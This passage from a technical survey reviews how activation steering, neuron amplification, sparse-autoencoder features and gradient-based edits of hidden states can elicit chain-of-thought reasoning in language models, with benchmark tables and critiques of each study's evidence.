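It is also unclear whether a base model and its instruct version share the same direction. Hong and colleagues measured how closely the states lined up with the vector at each layer, and in three of the four families the two versions showed similar patterns. But if each model is compared with its own vector, the patterns can match even if the vectors differ. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate the two kinds of question, but notes that studying a model at a single stage cannot show whether the direction persists through further training.

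*Run-time Steering Can Surpass Post-Training*, a write-up from a 2025 bootcamp in Finland, repeats the method on smaller models. Its author steered the base model Llama-3.2-1B and its instruct version, and compared them with a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter thinking model on reasoning questions from MMLU-Pro. Steering at the best layer raised accuracy above the ordinary instruct model's and almost to the thinking model's 23%.

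The title overstates these results. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing earns a little over 10%, and 23% is a low score to beat. Further training had added only about three percentage points, so its gain was easy to surpass. The author also lists the missing controls, including random vectors, and expects the method to fail on problems that need long chains of thought. Still, this is one of the few attempts to raise a true base model's score with a contrastive vector.

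### Reasoning prompts against direct prompts

Comparing two instructions is closer to everyday use. In *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, Zhang and Viteri (2024) took about 300 questions and added to each either a request to think step by step or a request to answer immediately without elaboration. For each instruction, they averaged the hidden states over all token positions, including the text the model generated, and used the difference between the two averages as a vector. They then replaced the instruction with this vector, adding it either once while the model read the question or at every generated token. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the single addition needed a multiplier of 20, compared with 1 for adding the vector at every token.

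On GSM8K, this model scored 73.9% when prompted to reason, 79.2% when the vector was added once, and 78.3% when it was added continuously. Across four benchmarks, adding the vector beat prompting by an average of 1.7 points for Llama and up to 1.3 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. A vector can therefore replace the instruction to reason, at least in these two instruct models.

The results table has no row for the models with neither the instruction nor the vector, so the vector's own contribution is unknown. Instruct models often reason step by step without being asked. In one example from the paper, about a basketball tournament, the unedited Mistral model already lists its steps, but it multiplies six people per team by four schools and leaves out the fact that each school sent two teams. The edited model includes both teams, which corrects a mistake in the existing chain of thought.

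He et al. also used instruct models and produced a similar switch with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder instead of an average difference. They found that using the feature gave little or no further benefit when the prompt already asked for reasoning.

### Long reasoning against short reasoning

Thinking models often plan, check and start again in their long solutions. In *Unlocking General Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that separates this style from an ordinary chain of thought. Their method, GLoRE, combines two vectors.

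The first is a difference of means. The researchers gave the model each of a set of mathematics problems twice, followed once by a long solution and once by a short one, and recorded the model's state at the last token each time. The long solutions averaged 2,628 tokens and the short ones 401. The average difference between the two states is the long-reasoning vector p, which the researchers add to the state of the first token so that it can influence all later tokens.

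The second vector depends on the question and is meant to supply information about its subject, while p supplies the style. The researchers stored the hidden states of solved problems from mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. For a new question, the program finds the eight stored questions whose states point in directions most similar to that of the new question's state. It averages the states recorded after their short solutions and adds the result at the new question's last token.

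After each addition, GLoRE rescales the state to its original length:

h′ = (h + λp) × ‖h‖ / ‖h + λp‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and λ, set to 0.1, is the strength. In the two-dimensional example, the edit turned (2, 1), which has length 2.24, into (3.5, 1.5), which has length 3.81. Rescaling would give (2.06, 0.88), with length 2.24 again. The state turns towards the vector without growing, which makes it less likely that the later layers receive something far outside their usual range.

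Tang and colleagues tested two instruct models and no base model. In the table below, "step-by-step prompt" means the model was asked to reason but given no examples, and "long examples" means the prompt also included solved problems with long solutions. RoT is an earlier steering method that contrasts prompts with and without a request for reasoning. Fine-tuning used 100 long solutions from each of the four subjects.

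| Model and method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, step-by-step prompt | 72.8% | 13.3% | 47.5% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, long examples | 69.8% | 6.7% | 42.5% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RoT | 73.8% | 16.7% | 52.5% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuning | 74.8% | 23.3% | 60.0% | 35.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GLoRE | 76.2% | 26.7% | 60.0% | 36.4% |
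| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, step-by-step prompt | 48.2% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, long examples | 45.6% | 6.7% | 27.5% | 20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RoT | 49.4% | 10.0% | 32.5% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning | 50.2% | 13.3% | 35.0% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GLoRE | 51.6% | 16.7% | 35.0% | 30.3% |

GLoRE scored at least as high as every other method on all four tests. For both models, it beat fine-tuning by only seven problems on MATH-500, one on AIME and two on GPQA, and tied it on AMC. Fine-tuning on 400 solutions is also a modest baseline compared with the training behind a thinking model. The RoT rows help fill the gap in Zhang and Viteri's results. When the prompt already asked for reasoning, a vector that separates reasoning prompts from direct prompts added about one point on MATH-500.

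The gain over the step-by-step prompt is larger. Qwen solves 17 more problems on MATH-500 and four more on AIME, although a difference of four on a 30-problem exam is weak evidence. Llama's GPQA score rises from 20.2% to 30.3%, but the starting score is below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of the rise may come from giving a usable answer more often.

Tang and colleagues also removed each part in turn. With p alone, Qwen scored 74.2% on MATH-500, solving seven more problems than with the prompt. With the retrieved vector alone, it scored 73.4%. When they instead replaced p with the average state after long solutions, without subtracting anything, the full method scored 75.4% rather than 76.2%. With the same change, Llama solved two fewer problems on MATH-500 and no fewer on GPQA. The comparison between long and short reasoning, the method's central idea, therefore added very little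 beyond the long texts themselves.

Two further points limit GLoRE as evidence of hidden ability. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview, a thinking model, so the vectors contain some outside information about what long reasoning looks like. The researchers also compared strengths, layers and numbers of retrieved states on MATH-500, which is one of the tests they report.

Most importantly, the experiment used instruct models, so an edit that lengthens their reasoning may draw on what they learned after pretraining. Showing that pretraining was enough would require repeating the experiment on a corresponding base model, Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B.

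### Choosing a direction for each step

GLoRE retrieves a different vector for each question but keeps it fixed throughout the answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Search for Truth from Reasoning* that the useful direction also changes during a solution, because planning, recalling a fact and doing algebra produce different kinds of hidden state.

They first cut solutions short, recorded the hidden state at the cut, and trained simple linear classifiers to predict from it whether the final answer would be correct. Cutting at arbitrary tokens gave about 55% accuracy, little better than chance. Cutting only at the ends of sentences gave more than 69%. Training a separate classifier for each of several groups of similar states gave about 78%, so the states contain information about correctness that no single direction captures well.

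Their method, DynaSteer, uses this signal in three stages. First, it generates several continuations from uncertain points in the model's solutions. It labels a sentence as good if every continuation reaches the correct answer and as bad if none does, and it discards the rest. Second, it groups the differences between good and bad states, and computes a vector for each group with Fisher's linear discriminant:

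v = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average good and bad states, and Σ is a matrix that describes how much the states vary within each set. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to entries that vary a lot within the sets. Suppose two entries vary independently, and good and bad states differ by 2 on average in each, but the first entry has a variance of 1 within the sets and the second has a variance of 16. The difference of means weights both entries equally, while Fisher's method gives the first 16 times the weight of the second.

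Third, DynaSteer watches the model's uncertainty as it writes. If a sentence is among the most uncertain and comes early enough in the solution, the program deletes it and has the model write it again with the vectors added. The strength for each vector is

η(h) = α · tanh(max(0, (m − v·h)/s))

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of v·h over the good states. A state that is already past the good average gets no push, and one far below it gets a push close to α. This is meant to protect solutions that are going well. By the researchers' measure, the plain difference of means pushed good states 39% as hard as bad ones.

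On MATH-500, DynaSteer raised Qwen3-1.7B from 69.2% to 74.8%, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 47.8% to 52.4%, and Qwen3-8B from 84.0% to 86.2%. All three models had been trained further after pretraining. With the difference of means in place of Fisher's method and everything else unchanged, Qwen3-1.7B scored 72.6%, a gain of 17 problems instead of 28. In a separate comparison under matched conditions, reinforcement learning reached 84.6% and DynaSteer 82.3%.

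Rewriting uncertain sentences gives the model a second chance even without a steering vector, so some of the improvement may come from the rewriting itself. The main ablations don't include a run that rewrites without steering. They do show that editing only uncertain sentences helps more by saving computation than by raising accuracy, since editing every sentence gave 75.2% on MATH-500.

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, match the vector to the model's current state more directly. At uncertain points in solutions to 200 practice problems, they had the model write 32 possible next steps, and another language model judged which ones made progress. They subtracted the average state of the unhelpful steps from the state of each helpful one, then grouped these differences by the state the model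 had been in before the step. When the model reaches an uncertain point in a new problem, the program finds the group that best matches its current state and adds one of that group's vectors, chosen at random, while the model writes the next step.

Qwen3-8B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 67.6% to 71.0% with one attempt per problem, and from 75.2% to 81.9% when any of four attempts could count (pass@4). The researchers also removed components one at a time, and removing the matching of vectors to states had the largest effect. It lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's pass@4 over nine benchmarks by about 5% in relative terms.

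These experiments used Qwen3 models in thinking mode. When such models attempt a problem repeatedly, they tend to follow similar paths, and the researchers designed the method to address this weakness. Base models usually vary more from one attempt to the next, so the method may help them less.

Both studies suggest that successful attempts share some features, but only across similar problems or similar points in a solution. A program that picks a vector for each state can use these local patterns, while a single fixed vector averages over them. Both methods need more outside information, however, because DynaSteer needs correct answers to label its sentences and the other method needs a second model as a judge.

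### Separation between the groups and the strength of the effect

Researchers often justify a vector with a plot in which the two kinds of text form separate clouds. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested whether clouds that are further apart give a better vector. They tested 50 behaviours of Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, writing styles, deception and the imitation of famous people. They built each vector from 200 examples and had GPT-4.1 score the steered answers.

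The distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict how strongly the steered model showed the behaviour. The correlation was −0.045, and if the two were unrelated, a correlation at least that far from zero would arise about three times in four. The paper sometimes describes this distance as a difference in hidden states and sometimes as a difference in trait scores, which makes the result harder to interpret.

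Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that separation does predict success across 36 sets of two-choice questions about a chat model's opinions and personality. They measured distance relative to spread:

d′ = (m₊ − m₋) / s

where m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two groups along the vector and s is their typical spread. Groups 2 units apart have a d′ of 2 if the spread is 1, but only 0.25 if the spread is 8. Steering also worked better when the differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) confirms the link between d′ and steering success on the same 36 datasets. The two findings are compatible, because a large distance means little if the groups are also widely spread.

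Even when a vector worked on average, it often failed on individual questions. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, about a third of the answers shifted the opposite way from what was intended, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Vectors built from the same questions with different prompts had similar effects but sometimes pointed in almost unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. If the same holds for reasoning, a vector that works may be only one of many directions that encourage it.

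None of these experiments tested mathematics, but one result from Bas and Novak is relevant to hidden ability. For personality traits, steering matched or slightly beat prompting, with an average score of 90.8 out of 100 compared with 87.9. For famous people such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. The prompting score shows that the model knew enough to play these roles, but a fixed vector did not bring that knowledge out. Writing out intermediate steps is a general way of answering, so it may be as easy to steer as a personality trait. A single average direction is less likely to help a model choose the right theorem for a particular problem, because that choice depends on specific knowledge.

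## Amplifying single neurons and features

Adding an averaged vector to the hidden state changes almost every entry, including many unrelated to reasoning. Some researchers instead look for a few neurons or features that matter for reasoning and change only those.

### Neurons that respond to long reasoning

When a layer transforms a token's hidden state, it first computes a longer list of intermediate numbers. Each entry is a *neuron*, and its value is the neuron's activation. Every neuron has a fixed direction, which the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the activation. Doubling the activation doubles this contribution, but multiplying an activation of zero has no effect.

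Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, amplified neurons in true base models. They first gave 2,000 MATH training problems to a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and kept 160 pairs of contrasting answers. One answer in each pair was correct, ran to more than 1,000 tokens and contained phrases such as "wait" or "let me double check". The other was wrong, shorter and free of such phrases. They ran the base model over both sets of answers, averaged the difference in each neuron's activation, and chose the 150 neurons with the largest differences.

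The two sets differ in length, wording and correctness. A neuron that only responds to the word "wait" would rank high, because the selection put such words in only one set. The location of the neurons is consistent with this. Very few are before layer 18, and more than half are in the last layer. A last-layer neuron's output doesn't pass through any later layer, so it can affect the rest of the solution only by changing which token comes next.

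In both the base model and the distilled model, the top-ranked neuron's activation was close to zero on most tokens and rose sharply at "wait". In the instruct model it hardly rose. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training on many short answers left the neuron inactive, which would make base models easier to push into long reasoning than instruct models. But the evidence comes from one neuron on a few questions, and two networks could show similar curves just because both detect the same word.

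The edit imitates this rise and fall. At a distance of t tokens after "wait", it replaces a neuron's activation A with

A′ = A · (1 + α f(t)), where f(t) = a − b · log(t + c)

For Qwen2.5-7B, Zhao and colleagues fitted a = 0.17, b = 0.033 and c = −0.997, and set the strength α to 4. If the logarithm is natural, the formula multiplies the activation by about 2.4 at the first token after "wait", 1.7 at the second, 1.4 at the tenth and 1.07 at the hundredth. After about 170 tokens, it would start to reduce the activation.

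The base model seldom writes "wait" by itself, so when a sentence contains at least five digits, the program starts the next one with "wait", then inserts no more for four sentences. The researchers also tested the forced word and the amplification separately, along with a version that amplifies by a constant factor. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 for three base models. "Reflection" is the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that contain a phrase from a list of reflective wordings.

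| Intervention | Reflection, Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.2% | 68.0% | 9.8% |
| Forced "wait" | 47.8% | 66.0% | 64.0% | 7.6% |
| Constant amplification | 11.4% | 69.2% | 64.2% | 5.0% |
| Forced "wait" and constant amplification | 45.4% | 66.4% | 62.6% | 3.8% |
| Forced "wait" and decaying amplification | 49.4% | 72.0% | 76.0% | 11.8% |

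In Qwen2.5-7B, the full method made reflective wording almost five times as common and raised accuracy by 2.8 points, or 14 problems. Nearly all of the extra reflective wording came from the forced word "Wait", since amplifying the neurons without it barely changed the rate. "Wait" is on the list of reflective phrases, so the measure seems to include the program's own insertions.

Forcing "wait" lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, and the decaying amplification raised it by more than that. The same pattern holds in the other two models. The decay matters surprisingly much, since constant amplification of the same neurons had no effect or lowered accuracy. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results for decaying and constant amplification differ by 13.4 points. The paper does not describe a separate set of problems for choosing the strength, the number of neurons or the five-digit rule, and it includes no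 run with 150 random neurons, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the chosen neurons and how much from a search over settings.

The improvement is consistent. Zhao and colleagues tested seven base models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two or three benchmarks each. The full method scored higher than the unedited model in 16 of the 17 comparisons and tied in the other. Most of the gains are small in absolute terms. Qwen2.5-7B solved five more of the 40 AMC problems and 11 more of the 198 GPQA questions. A score near 70% on MATH-500 has a standard error of about two points, so some of the 2.8-point gain could be due to chance.

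Qwen2.5-7B also had little room to improve. Karan and Du's RL-trained version of the same model scored 74.0% on MATH-500, only 4.8 points above the unedited score here. Llama-3.1-8B had far more room, since Tang and colleagues report that the corresponding instruct model scores 48.2% when prompted to reason step by step. The edit raised the base model's score from 9.8% to 11.8%.

The paper's example shows how a forced "wait" can help without correcting anything. Asked how many positive divisors 196 has, the unedited Qwen2.5-7B factors it correctly as 2² × 7², writes the formula for counting divisors, and stops before using it. The edited model writes the same steps, then writes that it sees a mistake, although there is none, and repeats the factorisation. It then applies the formula and gets the right answer, 9. The last sentence before "wait" contained more than five digits, so the program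 probably inserted the word, and it helped by keeping the model writing.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a small amplifier for 100 neurons in the last layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 817 solved problems. The resulting model scored 90.2% on MATH-500, compared with 91.6% when they trained all the weights. The run updated only 1.51% of the parameters, but nearly all of these were in adapters in the other 63 layers, so the high score is little evidence of what amplifying the 100 neurons does.

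### Reflective wording and correct answers

Thinking models write "wait" and correct themselves often, and they also solve more problems. It is tempting to treat such wording as a sign of better reasoning, and Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined whether it is. They collected 15,282 answers from 15 models, most of them thinking or instruct models, and had GPT-4o mark which of nine behaviours each answer contained. For each behaviour b they computed

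Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

Among the text-only models, answers that contained a self-correction were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 58.9% for answers without one. Answers that expressed doubt were right 51.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for those that didn't. Accuracy was almost the same whether or not an answer considered alternative cases. Yet training for reasoning increases these behaviours most. On MATH-500, the thinking models corrected themselves in 54.6% of answers and the comparison models in 12.5%.

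A model may express doubt mainly on hard problems, which would give doubt a negative lift even if it helped. To allow for this, the researchers had the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times, and compared answers to the same problem. In the thinking version, answers with a self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than those without, and answers with doubt were right less than one point more often. In the instruct version, answers with a self-correction were right 8 points more often, and answers with doubt 9 points less often.

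Self-correction seems to matter most when the reasoning contains an error. Among answers in which GPT-4o found at least one failure of reasoning, those with a self-correction were correct more often than those without, by 39 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues' program inserts "wait" after any sentence with enough digits, whether or not the sentence contains an error, so it often makes the model reconsider a correct step. This may be why forced reflection alone lowered accuracy.

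Nyandwi and colleagues stress that a lift is a correlation. A model may correct itself successfully because it was already reasoning well. The highest lifts also deserve some caution because GPT-4o had access to the correct answer when it judged whether an answer's confidence matched the strength of its reasoning. Answers judged to match were right 99.6% of the time, and the rest only 20.0%.

They also ran a small experiment that changed the behaviour directly, by prompting Qwen3-4B-Thinking to express doubt at every step, even when fairly confident. The share of MATH-500 answers with expressed doubt rose from 55.0% to 97.6%, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 46.3%. Such a prompt also changes other properties of the answer. Still, the result agrees with that of forcing "wait" in base models. More reflective wording can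 come with worse answers, so a higher reflection rate is not evidence that an edit has brought out reasoning ability.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a single concept often involves many neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network that tries to describe hidden states in cleaner units. It turns a hidden state h into a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

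z = φ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the lists b₁ and b₂ are the autoencoder's own weights, φ is a function that sets weak entries to zero, and ĥ is the rebuilt state. Each entry of z is a *feature*, and each feature has a direction in the hidden state, which is its column of W₂. Training makes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Ω(z)

as small as possible. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt state, Ω(z) measures how much the list uses its entries, and λ sets the balance. Some autoencoders drop the second term and simply keep a fixed number of the largest entries. For Qwen3-0.6B, He and colleagues trained one with 32 times as many features as the hidden state has entries, of which at most 192 can be active at a token.

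Suppose a hidden state has two entries and three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The state (3, 4) equals 3 units of the first direction plus 4 of the second, or 5 units of the third alone. If Ω adds up the entries of z, the penalty is 7 for the first description and 5 for the second, so the autoencoder uses the third feature. If that feature appears whenever the model is about to write out its working, researchers can read and change a single number, the feature's entry in z.

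### Switching one feature on

He and colleagues looked for such a feature in two stages. They took 1,000 GSM8K training questions and gave each to the model with a direct prompt and with a prompt to reason step by step. At the first step of the answer, before the model had written anything, they recorded every feature. They ranked the features by the size of

Δz = (average with the reasoning prompt) − (average with the direct prompt)

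This is a difference of means, computed separately for each feature. It finds features that respond to the change of prompt, regardless of their effect. So in the second stage, they amplified each leading candidate on its own and kept those that reliably had the wanted effect. This left one feature for each Llama model, five for each Qwen model and ten for each Gemma model.

To switch a feature on, they add α times its typical size to its value before φ acts. Zhao and colleagues' multiplication cannot wake a neuron that is at zero, but this addition can activate a silent feature. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, α is 15. The edited list then has to become a hidden state again, and here the autoencoder's imperfect copy would cause trouble. If the true state is (3.1, 3.9) and the autoencoder rebuilds it as (3, 4), putting the rebuilt version into the model would also change things that nobody meant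 to edit. He and colleagues insert only the difference that the edit makes:

h′ = h + (ĥ_edited − ĥ)

Adding two units of the feature (0.6, 0.8) moves the rebuilt state from (3, 4) to (4.2, 5.6). Adding the difference, (1.2, 1.6), to the original state, (3.1, 3.9), gives (4.3, 5.5). The model continues from there, which keeps the details that the rebuilt state lost. When only one feature changes, the edit adds a multiple of one fixed direction, so it is a steering vector, though the researchers found the direction in a new way.

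They make this change once, at the first generated token. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, edited | Reasoning prompt | Reasoning prompt, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
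| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 82.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% | 92.8% |

The edit raises the score from 24.5% to 73.3%, but the starting score is low because the direct prompt tells the model to answer "directly without explanations", and the edit overrides that instruction. In five of the six models, the edited score is still below what an ordinary reasoning prompt achieves. In the sixth, it is 0.9 points higher. The edit thus switches the model between two ways of answering that the prompt already controls, and it gives little sign of ability that prompting can't bring out.

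The best evidence to the contrary is in the last column. Even with the reasoning prompt, the edit added 4.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 4.7 for Gemma-3-4B-Instruct. It changed the other four models' scores by between −0.1 and 1.4 points. But He and colleagues compared the edit with only one reasoning prompt per model family, so a better prompt might have gained as much.

The edit does have the practical advantage of shorter answers. The edited 70-billion-parameter Llama averaged 53 tokens per answer, compared with 268 for the reasoning prompt. On GPQA, neither method helped these models much, and the reasoning prompt often hurt. He and colleagues infer from this that the questions depend little on multi-step reasoning. But several of the models averaged close to 510 tokens on GPQA, so a length limit may have cut many answers short. In a distilled thinking model, whose answers ran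 to more than 3,500 tokens, the edit raised GPQA accuracy from 34.3% to 41.4%, and the reasoning prompt raised it to 42.9%.

### How specific the switch is

Amplifying random features from the same layer gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct an average score of 26.1% over ten runs, close to its 24.5% without an edit. The effect therefore comes from the chosen feature, not from disturbing the layer in general.

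He and colleagues also compared the features with a vector, the average difference between the hidden states after the two prompts. Applied at the same layer, the vector brought Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 68.4% on GSM8K, compared with 73.3% for the feature. The vector did much worse than the feature in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct (16.2% against 74.0%) and had no effect in Qwen3-4B (34.6% against 60.0%).

The features scored better in these results, but the comparison was somewhat uneven. The researchers chose the features by testing their effects, whereas they tuned only the strength of the averaged vector and applied it at a layer picked for the features. Zhang and Viteri's averaged vector, which used all token positions, did as well as a reasoning prompt in a similar Llama model. A well-built averaged vector can evidently trigger the same reasoning behaviour as the features, at least in Llama.

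When He and colleagues delayed the edit by even a few tokens, amplifying the single Llama feature lost nearly all its effect. With ten features, the effect faded more slowly as the delay grew. Without the edit, the most likely first tokens were a dollar sign and numbers such as 16 and 12. The edit made "Let", a common start to a worked solution, the most likely first token. Once the model has written that word, the edit may no longer be necessary.

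To test whether reasoning depends on these features, the researchers suppressed them. They gave Qwen3-4B the reasoning prompt and subtracted the contribution of its top 25 features at every token. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K and from 98.8% to 62.8% on a set of logic puzzles. The answers stayed about as long as before, so the model had not gone back to answering immediately.

This is a large effect, but suppressing 25 features throughout a solution can also damage abilities other than reasoning. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, suppressed the three most active features in one layer of a distilled Qwen model while it reasoned. The model's mathematical notation and the boxed format for its final answer both deteriorated. Suppressing one of the three also made its text longer and more repetitive. A grading program may mark a correct solution wrong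 if it cannot find the answer, so part of the drop He and colleagues measured could come from badly formatted answers. He and colleagues report a comparison with random features for the switching test but not for suppression, where it would have been just as useful.

### Whether the features represent reasoning

A feature that makes a model reason might represent a word or phrase that usually begins reasoning, rather than reasoning itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that sparse autoencoders are especially likely to pick up such cues.

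Their argument starts from a simplified hidden state with two components. The cue lies along one direction and is much the same in every piece of reasoning. The rest of what happens during reasoning varies from case to case and spreads over many directions. Suppose that all these directions are at right angles, and let xᵢ be the amount of direction i in the hidden state. An autoencoder that pays a price of λ per unit of activity will then store

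zᵢ = sign(xᵢ) · max(|xᵢ| − λ/2, 0)

which means that it shortens every amount by λ/2 and drops whatever is smaller than that. Let the cue have size 1, and let the rest also have total size 1, spread evenly over 100 directions at 0.1 each. If λ/2 is 0.2, the autoencoder keeps 0.8 of the cue and nothing of the rest, although both were equally large. With random amounts instead of equal ones, Ma and colleagues prove that the share of the rest that survives, measured by squared length, is on average at most

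2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, m is the number of directions and b is the size of the rest. In the example, u is 2 and the bound is 5.4%. With 400 directions, the bound falls below 0.01%. Real autoencoders learn their directions from data and can have far more features than this model allows, so the proof is a reason for suspicion, but the question still needs to be tested by experiment.

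They selected features by contrast, as in earlier work such as *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* by Li, Wang and colleagues. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning texts from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became clearly more active.

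That range favors the critics' case because it counts effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations and uses the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. The lowest share came from a layer of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, where 23 of the 100 features showed a large effect, 22 a smaller one and 55 little or none.

Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that had passed this test. For each one, they used Gemini 3 Pro to guess what the feature responded to and to try, up to ten times, to write two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that raised the feature above half of its usual maximum, and faithful paraphrases of real reasoning that left it below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features passed this second test. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of "We are given".

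It is striking that none of the 248 features passed, but the test is severe. Someone who searches hard enough can probably find exceptions to most useful detectors, and the researchers did not run the same search on features for simpler things, such as a language or a topic. If those features also failed, the result would be evidence about individual features more than about reasoning. The researchers also acknowledge that information about reasoning may be spread over many features, in which case no single feature could pass.

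They also ran a small steering test with three features in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct. Accuracy on AIME stayed at 26.7% with one feature and fell to 20.0% and 10.0% with the other two. GPQA accuracy fell with all three, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%. This does not contradict He and colleagues, who edited a single token and kept only features that had already worked when switched on.

Some of He and colleagues' controls address the worry about cues. The team recorded the features before the model had written anything, so the features could not be responding to the wording of a chain of thought. They also wrote an imitation reasoning prompt, which asked the model to restate the problem step by step, using words like "First" and "Therefore", but not to calculate anything. The Llama feature was even less active with this prompt than with the direct one, but it was strongly active with three others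 that asked the model to think carefully, to solve the problem carefully or to explain its answer. So the feature does not seem to track only connecting words or long answers.

The feature could still be responding to other cues. The three alternative prompts and the original reasoning prompt all end by asking for the answer in a set form that begins with "Therefore", while the direct prompt and the printed text of the imitation prompt do not. The feature could be responding to that request. It could also encode that the response will begin with "Let", which would fit the change in the first token. Ma and colleagues describe this possibility, in which steering a cue feature makes the model write the cue and the model then continues as it normally would after that cue. Neither group tested the other's features, so nobody has yet tested the Llama feature with inserted tokens or paraphrases.

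The feature's activity also suggests that it is one of several triggers. Over 200 GSM8K questions, its average peak early in the answer was 0.10 with the reasoning prompt and 0.01 with the direct prompt. The correlation between prompt and activity was 0.14, so the choice of prompt explains about 2% of the variation in activity. A reasoning prompt must therefore usually work with little contribution from this feature. With the reasoning prompt, the feature was no more active in correct answers than in wrong ones. When the researchers repeated the search with GPQA and with the logic puzzles, any two of the three top-25 lists shared only about four to eleven features.

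Whether the feature represents reasoning or a phrase that triggers it matters less for the question of hidden ability. The model does the arithmetic after the edit ends, so the skill must be in its weights either way. But none of the models He and colleagues used was a base model, so later training may have supplied the skill, the feature that triggers it, or both. Autoencoders also exist for base models, including the one Ma and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B. Running the same search on a base model, with a good reasoning prompt as the baseline, would show whether pretraining alone produces such a feature.

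## Vectors fitted by optimisation while the weights stay fixed

Unlike the edits described so far, which start from a comparison between two kinds of text, optimisation starts from a score that researchers want to raise. A program adjusts the edit in small steps until the score stops improving, so the resulting edit depends on the score chosen. Each step follows the *gradient*, which lists how much the score would change if each adjustable number rose slightly. Developers train a model's weights in the same way, so these methods involve learning even though the weights stay fixed.

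### Moving a hidden state until a classifier accepts it

A fixed steering vector changes every hidden state in the same way, including those that need no change. In *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, Wang, Ma and Xu instead compute a separate change for each state while the model runs. They test the method on four base models.

To build a classifier, the researchers had Mistral-7B answer each GSM8K training question ten times, forcing a different first token each time. GPT-4o sorted the answers into those with step-by-step reasoning and those without, and the researchers kept 2,000. They ran these answers through each base model and trained a small network f at each layer. Its output f(h) estimates the probability that the hidden state h comes from an answer with reasoning.

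On a new question, the program checks the states in the half of the layers where the classifiers work best. If f(h₀) is below 0.5 for the original state h₀, the program searches for a state h that makes

log f(h) − λ‖h − h₀‖²

as large as possible. The first term favours states that look like reasoning. The second penalises distance from h₀ and is meant to keep the text fluent. Both terms come from Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a state given reasoning is proportional to p(reasoning | h) · p(h). The classifier supplies the first factor, and a bell curve centred on h₀ supplies the second.

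The program repeats the update

h ← h + α∇[log f(h) − λ‖h − h₀‖²] + √α · z

where ∇ is the gradient, z is random noise that helps the search avoid getting stuck, and α is a step size that shrinks as f(h) approaches 0.9. It stops at 0.9 or after 200 steps.

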